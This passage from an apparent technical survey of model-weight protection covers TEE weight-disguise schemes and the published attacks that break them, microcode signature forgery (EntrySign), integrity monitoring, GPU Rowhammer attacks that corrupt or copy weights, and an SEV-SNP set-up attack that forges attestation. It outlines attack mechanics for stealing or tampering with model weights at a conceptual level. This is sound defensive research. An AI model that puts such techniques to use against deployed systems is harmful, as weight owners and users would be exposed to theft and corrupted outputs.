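| Sparse mask | Adds secret numbers to a few entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | Nearly all entries, unchanged |
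| Low-rank mask | Adds a mixture of a few secret vectors to each column | Subtracts the effect of those vectors | The part of each column that lies outside the directions of those vectors |

### Game of Arrows

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) tested how well such disguises protect language models. Its attack exploits the common practice of building a private model by fine-tuning a public base model, meaning training it further on private data. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so each private column points in nearly the same direction as the public column it came from. Permutation and scaling don't change a column's direction. For example, when the TEE scales (3, 4) by 7, the result, (21, 28), points the same way.

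Suppose the public model has the column (3.1, 3.9) where the private one has (3, 4). The attack, ArrowMatch, compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The disguised column (21, 28) scores 0.9996 against (3.1, 3.9) but only 0.43 against another public column, (5, −1), so the attacker knows its original position. The match is clearer in real models, where columns have hundreds of entries and unrelated ones are nearly perpendicular. The attacker then queries the model and uses the answers to help estimate the columns' lengths.

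*Game of Arrows* reports tests of the ArrowMatch attack on five disguise schemes, four language models and seven datasets. ArrowMatch recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy and did about as well as if the owner had used no protection. The five schemes relied mainly on scaling and permutation, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Zhou and colleagues cite TransLinkGuard, which permutes columns, and Soter, which scales them, as examples of ArrowMatch's targets.

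The attack requires a public base model for comparison, so it matters most to companies that fine-tune open models. If a developer trained a model from scratch and never published an earlier version, the attacker has nothing to compare it with.

### ArrowCloak, the proposed repair

Wang and colleagues proposed a new scheme, ArrowCloak, that also changes the directions. The TEE combines the private columns into one secret vector v, adds a different multiple of v to each scaled column, and then shuffles the columns. Before the shuffle, a private column w has become

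p·w + q·v

where p and q are secret numbers chosen separately for each column. To undo this, the TEE has to multiply X by the single vector v, which is far less work than multiplying X by a matrix. The team reported that ArrowCloak resisted ArrowMatch 6.5 times better than the best earlier scheme. On a real SGX device, Wang and colleagues measured a total overhead 2.83 times lower than with the whole model in the TEE.

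Liu and colleagues broke the repair about a year later with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Every disguised column contains a multiple of the same vector v, so one direction stands out in the matrix, and singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can find it. The attack removes that direction from both the disguised columns and the public ones. A column with 768 entries still has 767 dimensions left, more than enough to match columns as before. The attack then estimates each column's scale and its share of v. It needs only the disguised weights and the public base model, not queries or training data.

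Liu and colleagues tried this attack on six combinations of model and task, including image classifiers and image generators, and matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to more than 99% of test inputs. For BERT-base, a small language model, the attack took 11.5 seconds.

ArrowCloak's designers also claimed that it was secure because recovering the weights amounted to solving Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues reject this argument. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. The designers instead rewrote ArrowCloak in the notation of Learning with Errors, which at most shows that a solver for that problem could break ArrowCloak.

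Using many secret vectors instead of one makes the attack less effective. Liu and colleagues measured this on BERT-base using a test with two possible answers. They also compared the extra arithmetic the TEE must do with the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications inside it.

| Secret vectors | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE arithmetic, as a share of running everything inside |
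|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the stolen model agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would, but by then the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. This comparison is based on operation counts, and actual delays would depend on the hardware.

Zhou and colleagues reached a more general result. They showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all combinations of the four in the first table, and that every such combination has the form

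(W + S + L) D Π

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Their attack, Collapse, works on this general form. They ran it on five schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The stolen models averaged about 90% accuracy. An attacker with the real weights would have reached 91.1%, and one with only the public base model and the same small set of task data 62.5%.

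Some designers change the secrets every few rounds so that an attacker cannot accumulate observations. Collapse exploits these changes by comparing four versions of the same matrix to separate the changing low-rank mask from the constant weights.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes both the rows and the columns of W. It cut the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, no better than having only the public model. However, they did not test it against a version of Collapse adapted to the new defence, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to resist, so this result is weak evidence that the new scheme will withstand later attacks.

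Splitting also saves less time than the share of arithmetic moved to the GPU would suggest. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one BERT-base block protected with ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, only 6 of which were GPU computation. Most of the rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and undoing the disguise. The prototype was written in Python, and better engineering would probably reduce both delays.

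### The attack on precomputed noise

Saini and colleagues found a weakness in the noise that a TEE uses to hide a secret permutation. The weakness does not depend on a public base model.

In TransLinkGuard, the GPU holds shuffled weights and passes intermediate results, called activations, to the TEE in their normal order. The TEE must shuffle the activations to match the next weight matrix before returning them. If it returned them unmasked, an attacker could compare the two versions and work out the secret order, so the TEE adds random noise m before shuffling. The GPU multiplies the masked activations by the shuffled weights, and the TEE then subtracts mW, the noise multiplied by the weights.

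Computing mW for new noise takes a full multiplication by W inside the TEE, which is the work the design was supposed to avoid. A shortcut is to generate a small number K of noise vectors at start-up and store the effect of each. For every query, the TEE mixes the stored vectors with new random coefficients:

m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

Mixing the stored effects in the same way gives mW. With K = 10, this reduces the memory for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B from 224 MB (in the protocol's number format) to about 0.7 MB, and the time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds.

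The coefficients change but the vectors do not, so the noise always lies in the same K-dimensional space. In the following two-dimensional example, K is 1, the stored noise vector is (1, 2), and the secret permutation swaps the two numbers. The attacker knows neither secret. (The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, but the idea is the same.)

- The attacker submits (0, 0). The TEE adds 3 × (1, 2), swaps, and returns (6, 3). A second attempt, with the coefficient 5, returns (10, 5). In both answers the first number is twice the second, so the attacker learns that noise always has this form.
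- For any answer (u, v), the attacker can now calculate u − 2v, which is zero for pure noise. This calculation is a filter that removes the mask.
- The attacker submits (1, 0). The TEE adds 4 × (1, 2) to get (5, 8), swaps, and returns (8, 5). The filter gives 8 − 10 = −2.
- Without a swap, the 1 would have stayed in first place and the filter would have given 1. In second place it gives −2, so the attacker knows that the TEE swaps the numbers.

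If the TEE had generated new noise for each query, the answers to (0, 0) would have pointed in all directions, and no filter would have removed them.

In LLaMA-3 8B, the space has 14,336 dimensions and the noise occupies 10 of them. Saini and colleagues needed 14,346 queries to recover the permutation of one layer.

| Model | Time to recover one layer's permutation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
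| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At that rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours with the team's single-threaded program. The attacker gets an exact copy of the model, which runs at full speed without a TEE. A larger K only lengthens the attack in proportion, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory could hold at most about 56 noise vectors per layer for this model. Mixing a random selection of the vectors each time does not help, because the noise remains in the same space.

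The team ran the attacks on simulations of the protocols, not on products in use. They do not list TransLinkGuard among the systems that explicitly adopt the shortcut, but argue that TransLinkGuard would need the shortcut to run a large model at a useful speed. The attacker must also choose what the TEE receives, which an insider who controls the GPU can do. The attacks on column directions, by contrast, assume an insider who follows the protocol and only watches. Rejecting all-zero inputs would be a poor defence because an attacker could send any input twice and subtract the answers, leaving only noise.

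A related attack on integrity requires only observing traffic. Soter and another scheme, TSQP, mix test inputs with known answers into the real data so the TEE can detect a GPU that returns false results. Soter builds its tests from ten fixed vectors. An attacker who collects two batches of traffic and finds the vector space they share can recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

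### The price of fresh noise

Generating new noise for every query would stop the attack on TransLinkGuard's permutation. Saini and colleagues measured the slowdown for LLaMA-3 8B on a server with SGX and an Nvidia A100 GPU. With a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) rose from 3.61 seconds to 187 seconds. When the server handled eight requests at once, output fell from 18.6 tokens per second to 0.5. The model ran 37 to 55 times slower with fresh noise than with the shortcut. Faster code could shorten the wait, but the TEE would still have to multiply by the whole matrix each time.

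Even with this overhead, a fine-tuned model would remain exposed. Fresh noise hides the order in which the TEE rearranges activations, but the shuffled weights on the GPU keep their directions, and ArrowMatch can recover the order from those directions. Protecting the model therefore requires both sound noise and a sound method of disguising the weights.

Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that the whole field faces the same dilemma. Schemes with security guarantees are slow because they exchange data with the TEE so often, and the efficient schemes are insecure. An owner can replace a broken scheme through a software update, but the update does not protect weights that an insider has already copied in disguised form.

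### CloakLM and Tessera

Neither CloakLM nor Tessera disguises the arithmetic, and they address different attackers. CloakLM (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged but obscures where they are in GPU memory. Standard inference software stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the layers and the weights within them, scatters the memory pages that hold them, and limits the PCIe bandwidth available to a thief, while still presenting an orderly layout to the inference software.

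CloakLM's threat model covers other customers' machines on the same network, other GPUs on the same connections, and people with physical access to the hardware. It assumes the host's operating system and drivers can be trusted, and excludes an attacker who has taken over the operating system, hypervisor or firmware. CloakLM therefore offers no protection against an insider who controls the host's software, because that insider could look up where each page is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

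The CloakLM paper reports near-native speed with LLaMA and Qwen models. It recommends CloakLM as an addition to confidential computing, whose latency overhead it puts at about 10–20%. That is well above the throughput loss Asad and Grunseid measured with tuned software, though latency and throughput are different measures. CloakLM could hinder an insider with physical access to a confidential GPU, which holds the weights unencrypted in memory.

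*Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a hardware design for small devices whose processor and AI accelerator share one main memory. The paper motivates the design by showing that, on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a user with administrator rights could read every weight of three small models from the shared memory without exploiting any flaw.

In Tessera, the weights stay encrypted in main memory. An encryption engine on the chip decrypts them 64 bytes at a time on their way to the accelerator, so unencrypted weights exist only briefly, in the accelerator's internal memory. The chip receives the model's key encrypted for that particular device, and no software on the processor can read the key. Tessera assumes a much stronger attacker than CloakLM does, one who controls the operating system and can also probe the memory chips or put old ciphertext back. Its threat model trusts the chip itself and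 excludes attacks that open the chip, induce faults in it, or exploit side channels in the encryption engine.

The reported overhead of 1.6% of memory bandwidth is a projection, because nobody has manufactured the design yet. On three existing platforms, Naskar measured 4 to 17 nanoseconds to prepare the decryption of a 64-byte piece and 39 to 72 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, so the engine could do most of its work while the data is being fetched. Naskar describes the resulting throughput figures as idealised upper limits, because the model omits some delays in real memory.

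Tessera uses AES in counter mode and derives each counter from the memory address, so ciphertext that an attacker moves to another address decrypts to nonsense. But counter mode alone does not detect changes made in place. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the decrypted weight flips, so a chip would need a separate integrity check.

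## Secure boot and runtime integrity monitoring: EntrySign and GPUHammer

A TEE does not make the code inside it trustworthy, so a model's owner also needs to know that the right software started and that nobody has since changed it or the weights. Secure boot and measured boot cover startup, and runtime integrity monitoring covers everything afterwards. EntrySign, a flaw that Google disclosed in 2025, let a host administrator bypass a signature check inside AMD's processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that an attacker can change a model's weights after they are loaded into GPU memory.

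### Signature checks and hash chains

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks. It begins with a small program that the manufacturer builds into the chip, where nobody can alter it. This program runs the firmware only if the firmware's signature is valid. The firmware then checks the boot loader, and the boot loader checks the operating system's kernel. If any check fails, the machine stops. The H100's security processors start in a similar way.

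On many servers, an administrator can turn secure boot off in the firmware settings or add another accepted signing key, so the host's secure boot gives a remote owner little assurance against an insider. TEEs rely instead on signatures that the processor checks and on measurements of the CVM.

Measured boot does not stop anything from running. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register, which software can extend but cannot set to a chosen value:

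new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. In a toy version, the register and the measurements have two digits each, and H divides the joined four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel are 41, 17 and 63.

1. Firmware: 0041 leaves 41.
2. Boot loader: 4117 leaves 43.
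3. Kernel: 4363 leaves 95.

The owner expects 95. If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement becomes 18, the second step gives 44 and the third gives 01, even though the kernel is unchanged. The altered boot loader cannot erase its own record, because the firmware measured it before running it.

With such a weak hash, however, it could still repair the register by reporting 60 as the kernel's measurement, because 4460 also leaves a remainder of 95. Nobody knows a practical way to compute such a correction for a real hash function such as SHA-256.

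TDX gives each CVM four such registers and includes them in its attestation reports. SEV-SNP's launch digest is computed similarly but stops changing once the virtual machine starts. To record software loaded later, a guest usually uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that holds these registers on ordinary servers.

| | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Someone with an accepted key signed every piece of software that started | Which version started, or whether it had known flaws |
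| Measured boot | Exactly which software started, and in what order | Whether that software is safe |

Neither method shows what is running now. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug an hour after start-up, the register still holds 95. The host may also change the conditions the software runs under. In Fabricked, untrusted firmware misconfigures the processor, and the attacker can turn on debug mode after attestation.

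### EntrySign

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that controls how the circuits carry out the more complex operations of ordinary programs. AMD can correct some processor faults by issuing a microcode patch. The processor loses the patch when the power goes off, so the firmware or the operating system loads it again at each start. The processor is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed.

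Google's team could craft arbitrary microcode patches that AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 would accept, according to Google's advisory, which Solar Designer (2025) reproduces in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to a security mailing list. The attack required administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. An insider who controls the host software already has those rights.

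A processor hashes AMD's public key to check that it is the right one, and it hashes the patch to check the signature. The flaw was that AMD used AES-CMAC for both hashes. AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes made by outsiders but is not designed to resist someone who has the key. In a second message in March 2025, Solar Designer quotes Google's explanation that a person with the key can follow the intermediate values and calculate a correction that restores the original result. The altered boot loader in the toy example did the same with the number 60.

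The key could not stay secret for long, because every Zen processor had to contain it and an attacker had to extract it from only one chip, perhaps with an electron microscope. Even this was unnecessary, because AMD had used an example key printed in a publication of NIST, the US standards agency. Google's researchers noticed this in an old Zen 1 processor and found that AMD had kept using the same key until at least Zen 4.

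With the key, the researchers could break the check in two ways. They made public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and they made patches that shared a valid signature with one AMD had signed.

### What EntrySign meant for SEV-SNP

Microcode controls the processor a CVM runs on, so whoever writes it is part of the trusted computing base. AMD rated EntrySign as high severity and said it could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a guest under SEV-SNP. According to Google, an attacker could also use it against Dynamic Root of Trust Measurement, a form of measured boot that begins after the machine is running. A valid chain of hashes provides little assurance if an attacker controls the microcode of the processor that computes it.

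Google's public demonstration, tested on a server processor and a laptop processor, was deliberately mild. The patch made RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, always return 4. It also marked each result as invalid, so a correctly written program would reject the number. The demonstration therefore did not extract weights or break any properly written CVM.

A hostile patch could leave out the warning. A CVM that relied on RDRAND would then create predictable keys, possibly including the key pair that attestation ties to the CVM. In that case, the host could work out the private key, intercept the broker's message and decrypt the key to the weights, while the attestation report remained genuine.

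### The repair and how an owner can check it

AMD replaced the weak function with a secure hash. But the faulty check is in the processor's read-only memory, so every chip still starts up with it. AMD therefore also updated the security processor, which now installs the new check before the ordinary processor cores can load a forged patch.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete repair needs a BIOS upgrade from the server's manufacturer, because operating-system updates cannot reach this early stage. The owner of the weights has to rely on the host's operator to install the upgrade, and that operator may be the insider the owner is trying to guard against.

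Attestation lets the model's owner check whether the operator has installed the update. An SEV-SNP report includes the version number of the security processor's firmware, which must be at least 0x18 (24 in decimal) on AMD's EPYC 7003 processors and at least 0x17 (23) on the EPYC 9004 series. The key broker should refuse to release the key to a machine with a lower number. The host cannot forge a higher number because the report's signing key depends on the firmware version. The check cannot help if someone copied the weights before the update.

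Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 3 February 2025. News had leaked in January, when the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page. AMD's bulletin did not list Zen 5, its newest processor generation, as affected until 7 April, when it said a corrected release for EPYC 9005 server processors was planned for that month.

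### Monitoring from inside and outside

Runtime monitoring can start with the machine's files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash a file when a program opens or runs it and add the hash to a measurement register. Linux's dm-verity keeps a tree of hashes for a read-only disk and checks each block as the system reads it. These checks are useful in a CVM because the host supplies the disk. The owner can put the expected hash of the weights into the measured image so that the CVM can reject a damaged or substituted file. But these checks only cover data on its way from the disk into memory.

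Other monitors run in the hypervisor and inspect a virtual machine's memory from outside. They were developed for data-centre operators who fear malicious software in the guest, because such software cannot easily disable a program in the hypervisor. They do not suit a CVM, where the hypervisor is the suspected attacker and cannot read the guest's private memory.

The same problem affects any monitor on a compromised host. The insider can stop it or replace it with a program that always reports success. More subtly, the insider can leave the monitor running and change what it reads. For example, an altered kernel can return the original file when the monitor reads it but run a different one. Signing each report does not help if its contents are false.

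A monitor inside the CVM is in a better position because it can read the guest's code and private memory, which the host cannot alter without breaking the TEE. SEV-SNP also provides four privilege levels within one virtual machine, so a small monitor at the highest level can watch an operating system at a lower one. An attacker who takes over the operating system through a bug would still have to defeat the monitor.

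The host can still pause the whole CVM, including the monitor. An owner could ask for a fresh signed status report every minute and withhold further keys if the reports stopped, but the key to the weights would already be in the CVM's memory. The owner also would not know whether the reports had stopped because of an attack or a failed cable.

Integrity monitoring also does little against theft. Copying weights does not change them, so every hash still matches after an attacker has read the whole model. A monitor might detect altered code that copies the weights, but it would not detect an attacker who reads memory through a hardware flaw.

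### The gap between check and use

A hash describes the data only at the moment the monitor reads it. Suppose a monitor checks the weights at 12:00 and 13:00. If an attacker changes a weight at 12:05 and restores it at 12:55, the model can produce false outputs for 50 minutes and both checks will still pass. To close the gap entirely, the hardware would have to authenticate data on every read, as the first SGX processors did for main memory.

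More frequent checks shorten the time before a change is detected, but they take more processing time, and larger models take longer to check. Assuming a round figure of 2 GB per second for one processor core, hashing one terabyte would take 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. A monitor running continuously at that speed would detect a random change after about four minutes on average. Sixteen cores would need about 31 seconds per pass if the memory could supply the data fast enough. All of these times are calculated from the assumed hashing speed.

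Checking only a sample of the weights takes less computation but often misses small changes. If each pass covers a random 1% of the weights, it has a 1% chance of finding a single altered weight, so the monitor needs 69 passes for a 50% chance of finding it.

Weights on a confidential GPU are harder to check, because the CVM has to read them back over the encrypted connection. At the H100's limit of about 4 GB per second, reading 80 GB takes about 20 seconds, and the transfer competes with the model's work. The GPU could hash the weights itself and return only the hash, but the owner would then have to trust the GPU's code and memory, which the following attacks corrupt.

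### GPUHammer

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row repeatedly and rapidly, which makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit in them may flip before the next refresh. The attacker never writes to the row that changes, so access rules for that row do not stop the attack.

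Researchers had known of Rowhammer in ordinary main memory for a decade. GPU memory seemed harder to attack because each read takes about four times as long there and refreshes come more often. Lin and colleagues compensated by reading from many threads at once, and came close to the maximum rate of 500,000 row activations per refresh period. The most sensitive row needed about 12,300 activations to flip a bit.

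The memory also has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The team inferred that it could track 16 rows in each bank, a block of memory that operates independently. Access patterns with 17 or more rows bypassed the defence.

GPUHammer tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With error correction off, it flipped eight bits in four memory banks. The same method produced no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory.

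The attacker in GPUHammer is another customer whose programs take turns with the victim's on the same GPU. The attacker finds a bit that flips in their own memory, then frees that memory. A common memory manager gives it to the next program that requests memory. In the experiment, this was the victim's program, which was loading a model. The attacker still holds the neighbouring rows and hammers them.

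### One bit in one weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. The 16-bit floating-point format has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number e, and ten fraction bits that form a number f. Except for special cases such as zero and infinity, its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For the number 0.5, s and f are zero and e is 14 (01110 in binary), so the value is 2^(14 − 15), or 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 30 (11110), and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15), or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead gives about 0.5005.

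The top exponent bit is zero in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. Flipping that bit to 1 therefore makes almost any weight enormous, and the error spreads through the later layers.

Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight under the vulnerable bit, and reported the most damaging result. With the two flips that hit the top exponent bit, eight attempts on average were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect. None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, so they could not do similar damage to models in that format.

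### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. It reports 34 bit flips in six banks of an A6000, again without error correction, nine of them in positions useful for the attack.

The attacker arranges for one of their own page tables to occupy a vulnerable location, then flips a bit so that an entry points somewhere else. They then get the GPU to place a second page table at that new location. The attacker can now edit this second table like ordinary data, and so can reach any address in the GPU's memory. The search for vulnerable bits took about three hours per useful flip, and the attack itself then took 17 seconds on average.

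This turns an integrity fault into a loss of confidentiality. The team copied the weights of language models of about 16 GB from GPU memory in roughly a minute and a half. They used the copies to identify each model's family and left rebuilding a working model to future research.

The attack damaged accuracy without altering the weights. It changed one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, while the library was in GPU memory. A search of 5,436 candidate branch instructions found one whose removal ruined the accuracy of all five classifiers and changed running time by less than 7%.

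| Model | Accuracy before | After one bit flip in a weight (GPUHammer) | After one change to library code (GPUBreach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. A monitor that hashes the weights would detect the damage in the third column but not in the fourth. Lin and colleagues consider the attack on the library stealthier because users cannot normally inspect the code in a GPU's memory. An attacker who controls the page tables might also direct a hashing program on the GPU to a clean copy of the weights.

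The team then used the GPU to attack the host. Nvidia's driver accepted certain messages from the GPU without checking their length, and an ordinary user gained full administrator rights by forging them. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on. A customer with no special rights could therefore become a host-software insider.

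### Error correction and GPUThor

Nvidia recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory system repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. On the A6000, turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests and took up about 6% of the memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default.

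The defence worked for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the built-in defence. With error correction off, four models of Nvidia workstation card produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The original GPUHammer method produced about 16 per gigabyte on the A6000.

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block. Four banks of an A6000 with error correction on produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it wrongly corrected as a single flip. A detected error that can't be repaired shuts the GPU down after about 10 milliseconds, but programs on the GPU can use the corrupted data until then. Lin and colleagues gained administrator rights on the host both by using corrupted data before the shutdown and through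 a wrong correction, although the first method required the IOMMU to be off. Preparation took four days and the attack under two minutes.

| Attack | Card and error correction | Flips found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000, off | 8 in four banks | Model accuracy near zero |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, off | 34 in six banks | Control of GPU memory and the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000, on | 94 detected errors and 1 silent error in four banks | Control of GPU memory and the host |

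No software update can remove the weakness from memory chips already in use. Nvidia could make the attacks harder by changing the driver to keep page tables away from user data and check every message from the GPU. Hardware that authenticated page tables cryptographically would stop the page-table attacks but would not protect the weights. The GPUThor team reported its findings in April 2026, and Nvidia asked for secrecy until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

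### Confidential GPUs

An insider who controls the host software would need Rowhammer only against a confidential GPU, and would first have to run a program on that GPU alongside the model. Nvidia assigns the whole GPU to one CVM, so no other customer's data sits in memory rows next to the weights. Lin and colleagues expected this arrangement to block GPUHammer but did not test it, and the GPUBreach paper lists confidential computing as "Unknown" in its table of vulnerable settings.

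There is no known published demonstration on a confidential H100-class GPU. The H100 also uses high-bandwidth memory, and these studies found no bit flips on cards with such memory. This is limited evidence that the H100 resists bit flips, because the researchers tested few such cards and error correction inside the memory chips can hide single flips.

The risk is greater when the owner allows other people's GPU programs inside the CVM, for example by letting customers run their own code alongside the model. Those programs would share the GPU's memory with the weights even if the GPU were assigned to only one CVM.

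## Fabricked and StackWarp: breaking AMD's protected virtual machines with software alone

An insider who controls the host software would gain more by breaking into the confidential virtual machine (CVM) than by flipping bits in GPU memory, because the CVM holds the decrypted weights and the keys for the GPU. Two attacks published at USENIX Security in 2026 break into CVMs on AMD processors without physical access to the machine. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, undermines SEV-SNP's memory protection while the server is setting it up. StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA, makes a running CVM execute its code incorrectly.

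### The reverse map table

Memory encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from damaging a CVM. The hypervisor decides which physical page each of the CVM's addresses maps to, so it could swap two pages or restore an old copy of one. SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table (RMP), which has an entry for every 4 KiB page of the server's memory. The entry records the page's owner and the address the owner should use to reach it. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST* that the processor checks this entry after translating an address and denies access unless both match.

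Suppose the table assigns physical page 900 to a CVM as its page 12. The owner does not match if the hypervisor tries to write to page 900, and the address does not match if the hypervisor maps the CVM's page 13 to it. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill about 34 million pages, and the protection of each page depends on its entry in the table.

The table is in main memory, so some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table. Before the host turns on SEV-SNP, these entries are not in force, so the hypervisor can write to the table freely. The Platform Security Processor (PSP), the small AMD processor that also signs attestation reports, then fills in the table, after which the hypervisor can no longer edit it. *RMPocalypse* (2025), an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, exploited this start-up phase on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the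 three processor generations with SEV-SNP.

### How the set-up writes get lost

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and links them with an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. The part that carries data, the Data Fabric, routes each request according to its address. Some addresses lead to main memory and others to devices such as network cards, which expose their controls as if they were memory.

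The PSP starts before the ordinary processor cores and sets the routes to memory. A core then runs the motherboard's UEFI firmware, which sets the routes to devices because the motherboard vendor knows which devices are present. On XCA, its website about such attacks, the ETH Zurich team traces the problem to this arrangement. AMD designed the interconnect for servers whose owners trusted the firmware. SEV-SNP treats the firmware as hostile but still lets it configure the interconnect that carries the PSP's writes.

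Schlüter and colleagues worked out the attack through a series of experiments on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware:

1. The UEFI firmware should ask the PSP to lock the device routes. The researchers removed this request, and the server still started with SEV-SNP available. The PSP had not checked that the lock was on.
2. They could not change the memory routes at any stage. They could change the device routes, however, and a device route may cover addresses that also belong to memory.
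3. When a processor core requested memory at an address with both kinds of route, it correctly reached memory. The PSP connects to the interconnect in the same way as a device, and its requests followed the device route instead.
4. The researchers placed a false device route over the RMP just before the PSP filled it in. The PSP's writes went to a place where no device responded, and the interconnect discarded them.
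5. The set-up finished and reported success. The table still had the contents that the hypervisor had put there, including entries that let the hypervisor edit it.

The same false route affects other parts of the server differently, which explains why the attack must target the PSP.

| Source of the memory request | Route that takes precedence | Effect of a false device route over the RMP |
|---|---|---|
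| Processor core | Memory | None |
| IOMMU, which checks devices' access to memory | Device | It reads meaningless entries and blocks the device |
| PSP | Device | Its set-up writes disappear |

AMD had anticipated part of this problem. The PSP maps the server's memory and checks that the RMP does not overlap any device, but the attacker changes the routes after the PSP has built the map. The researchers recommend that the PSP lock the routes itself and then rebuild the map. They could not explain why device routes take precedence. AMD's source code indicates that the PSP explicitly requests ordinary memory, so the cause may be a hardware fault or a lost signal. Only AMD can tell whether correcting the precedence itself would require a new processor.

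### Debug mode switched on after attestation

SEV-SNP has a debug mode in which the hypervisor can have the PSP decrypt any page of a CVM or replace the page's contents. This is useful during development, but it lets the hypervisor read any secrets the CVM holds. Debugging is allowed or forbidden by the guest policy, a set of options that the CVM's owner chooses and the PSP records at launch. The attestation report includes the policy, so a key broker can refuse to send the key to a CVM with debugging enabled.

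The PSP keeps the policy in the guest context page, which also contains the CVM's measurement. It encrypts this page, but only the RMP prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it. With Fabricked, the attacker can remove that restriction, wait until attestation is complete, and replace the encrypted block that contains the debug bit. The attacker cannot predict what the new ciphertext will decrypt to, but the debug bit has a 50% chance of decrypting to "enabled". If it does not, the attacker tries another value.

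Schlüter and colleagues ran this attack 1,006 times. On average, a run took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and the longest took 21 attempts. The CVM could not detect the failed attempts. The 100% success rate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* means that the attack always succeeds eventually, although about half of the first guesses fail.

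The second demonstration forged an attestation report, which worked every time and required no guessing. The attacker starts the image that the owner expects and saves its encrypted measurement, then starts a different image and writes the saved measurement into the new CVM's context page before that CVM requests a report. The attacker doesn't need to decrypt the measurement, because the PSP uses the same key for these pages until the host restarts. The PSP then signs a valid report that describes the wrong software. TEE.fail also produces false reports, but it requires physical access.

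### What Fabricked means for model weights

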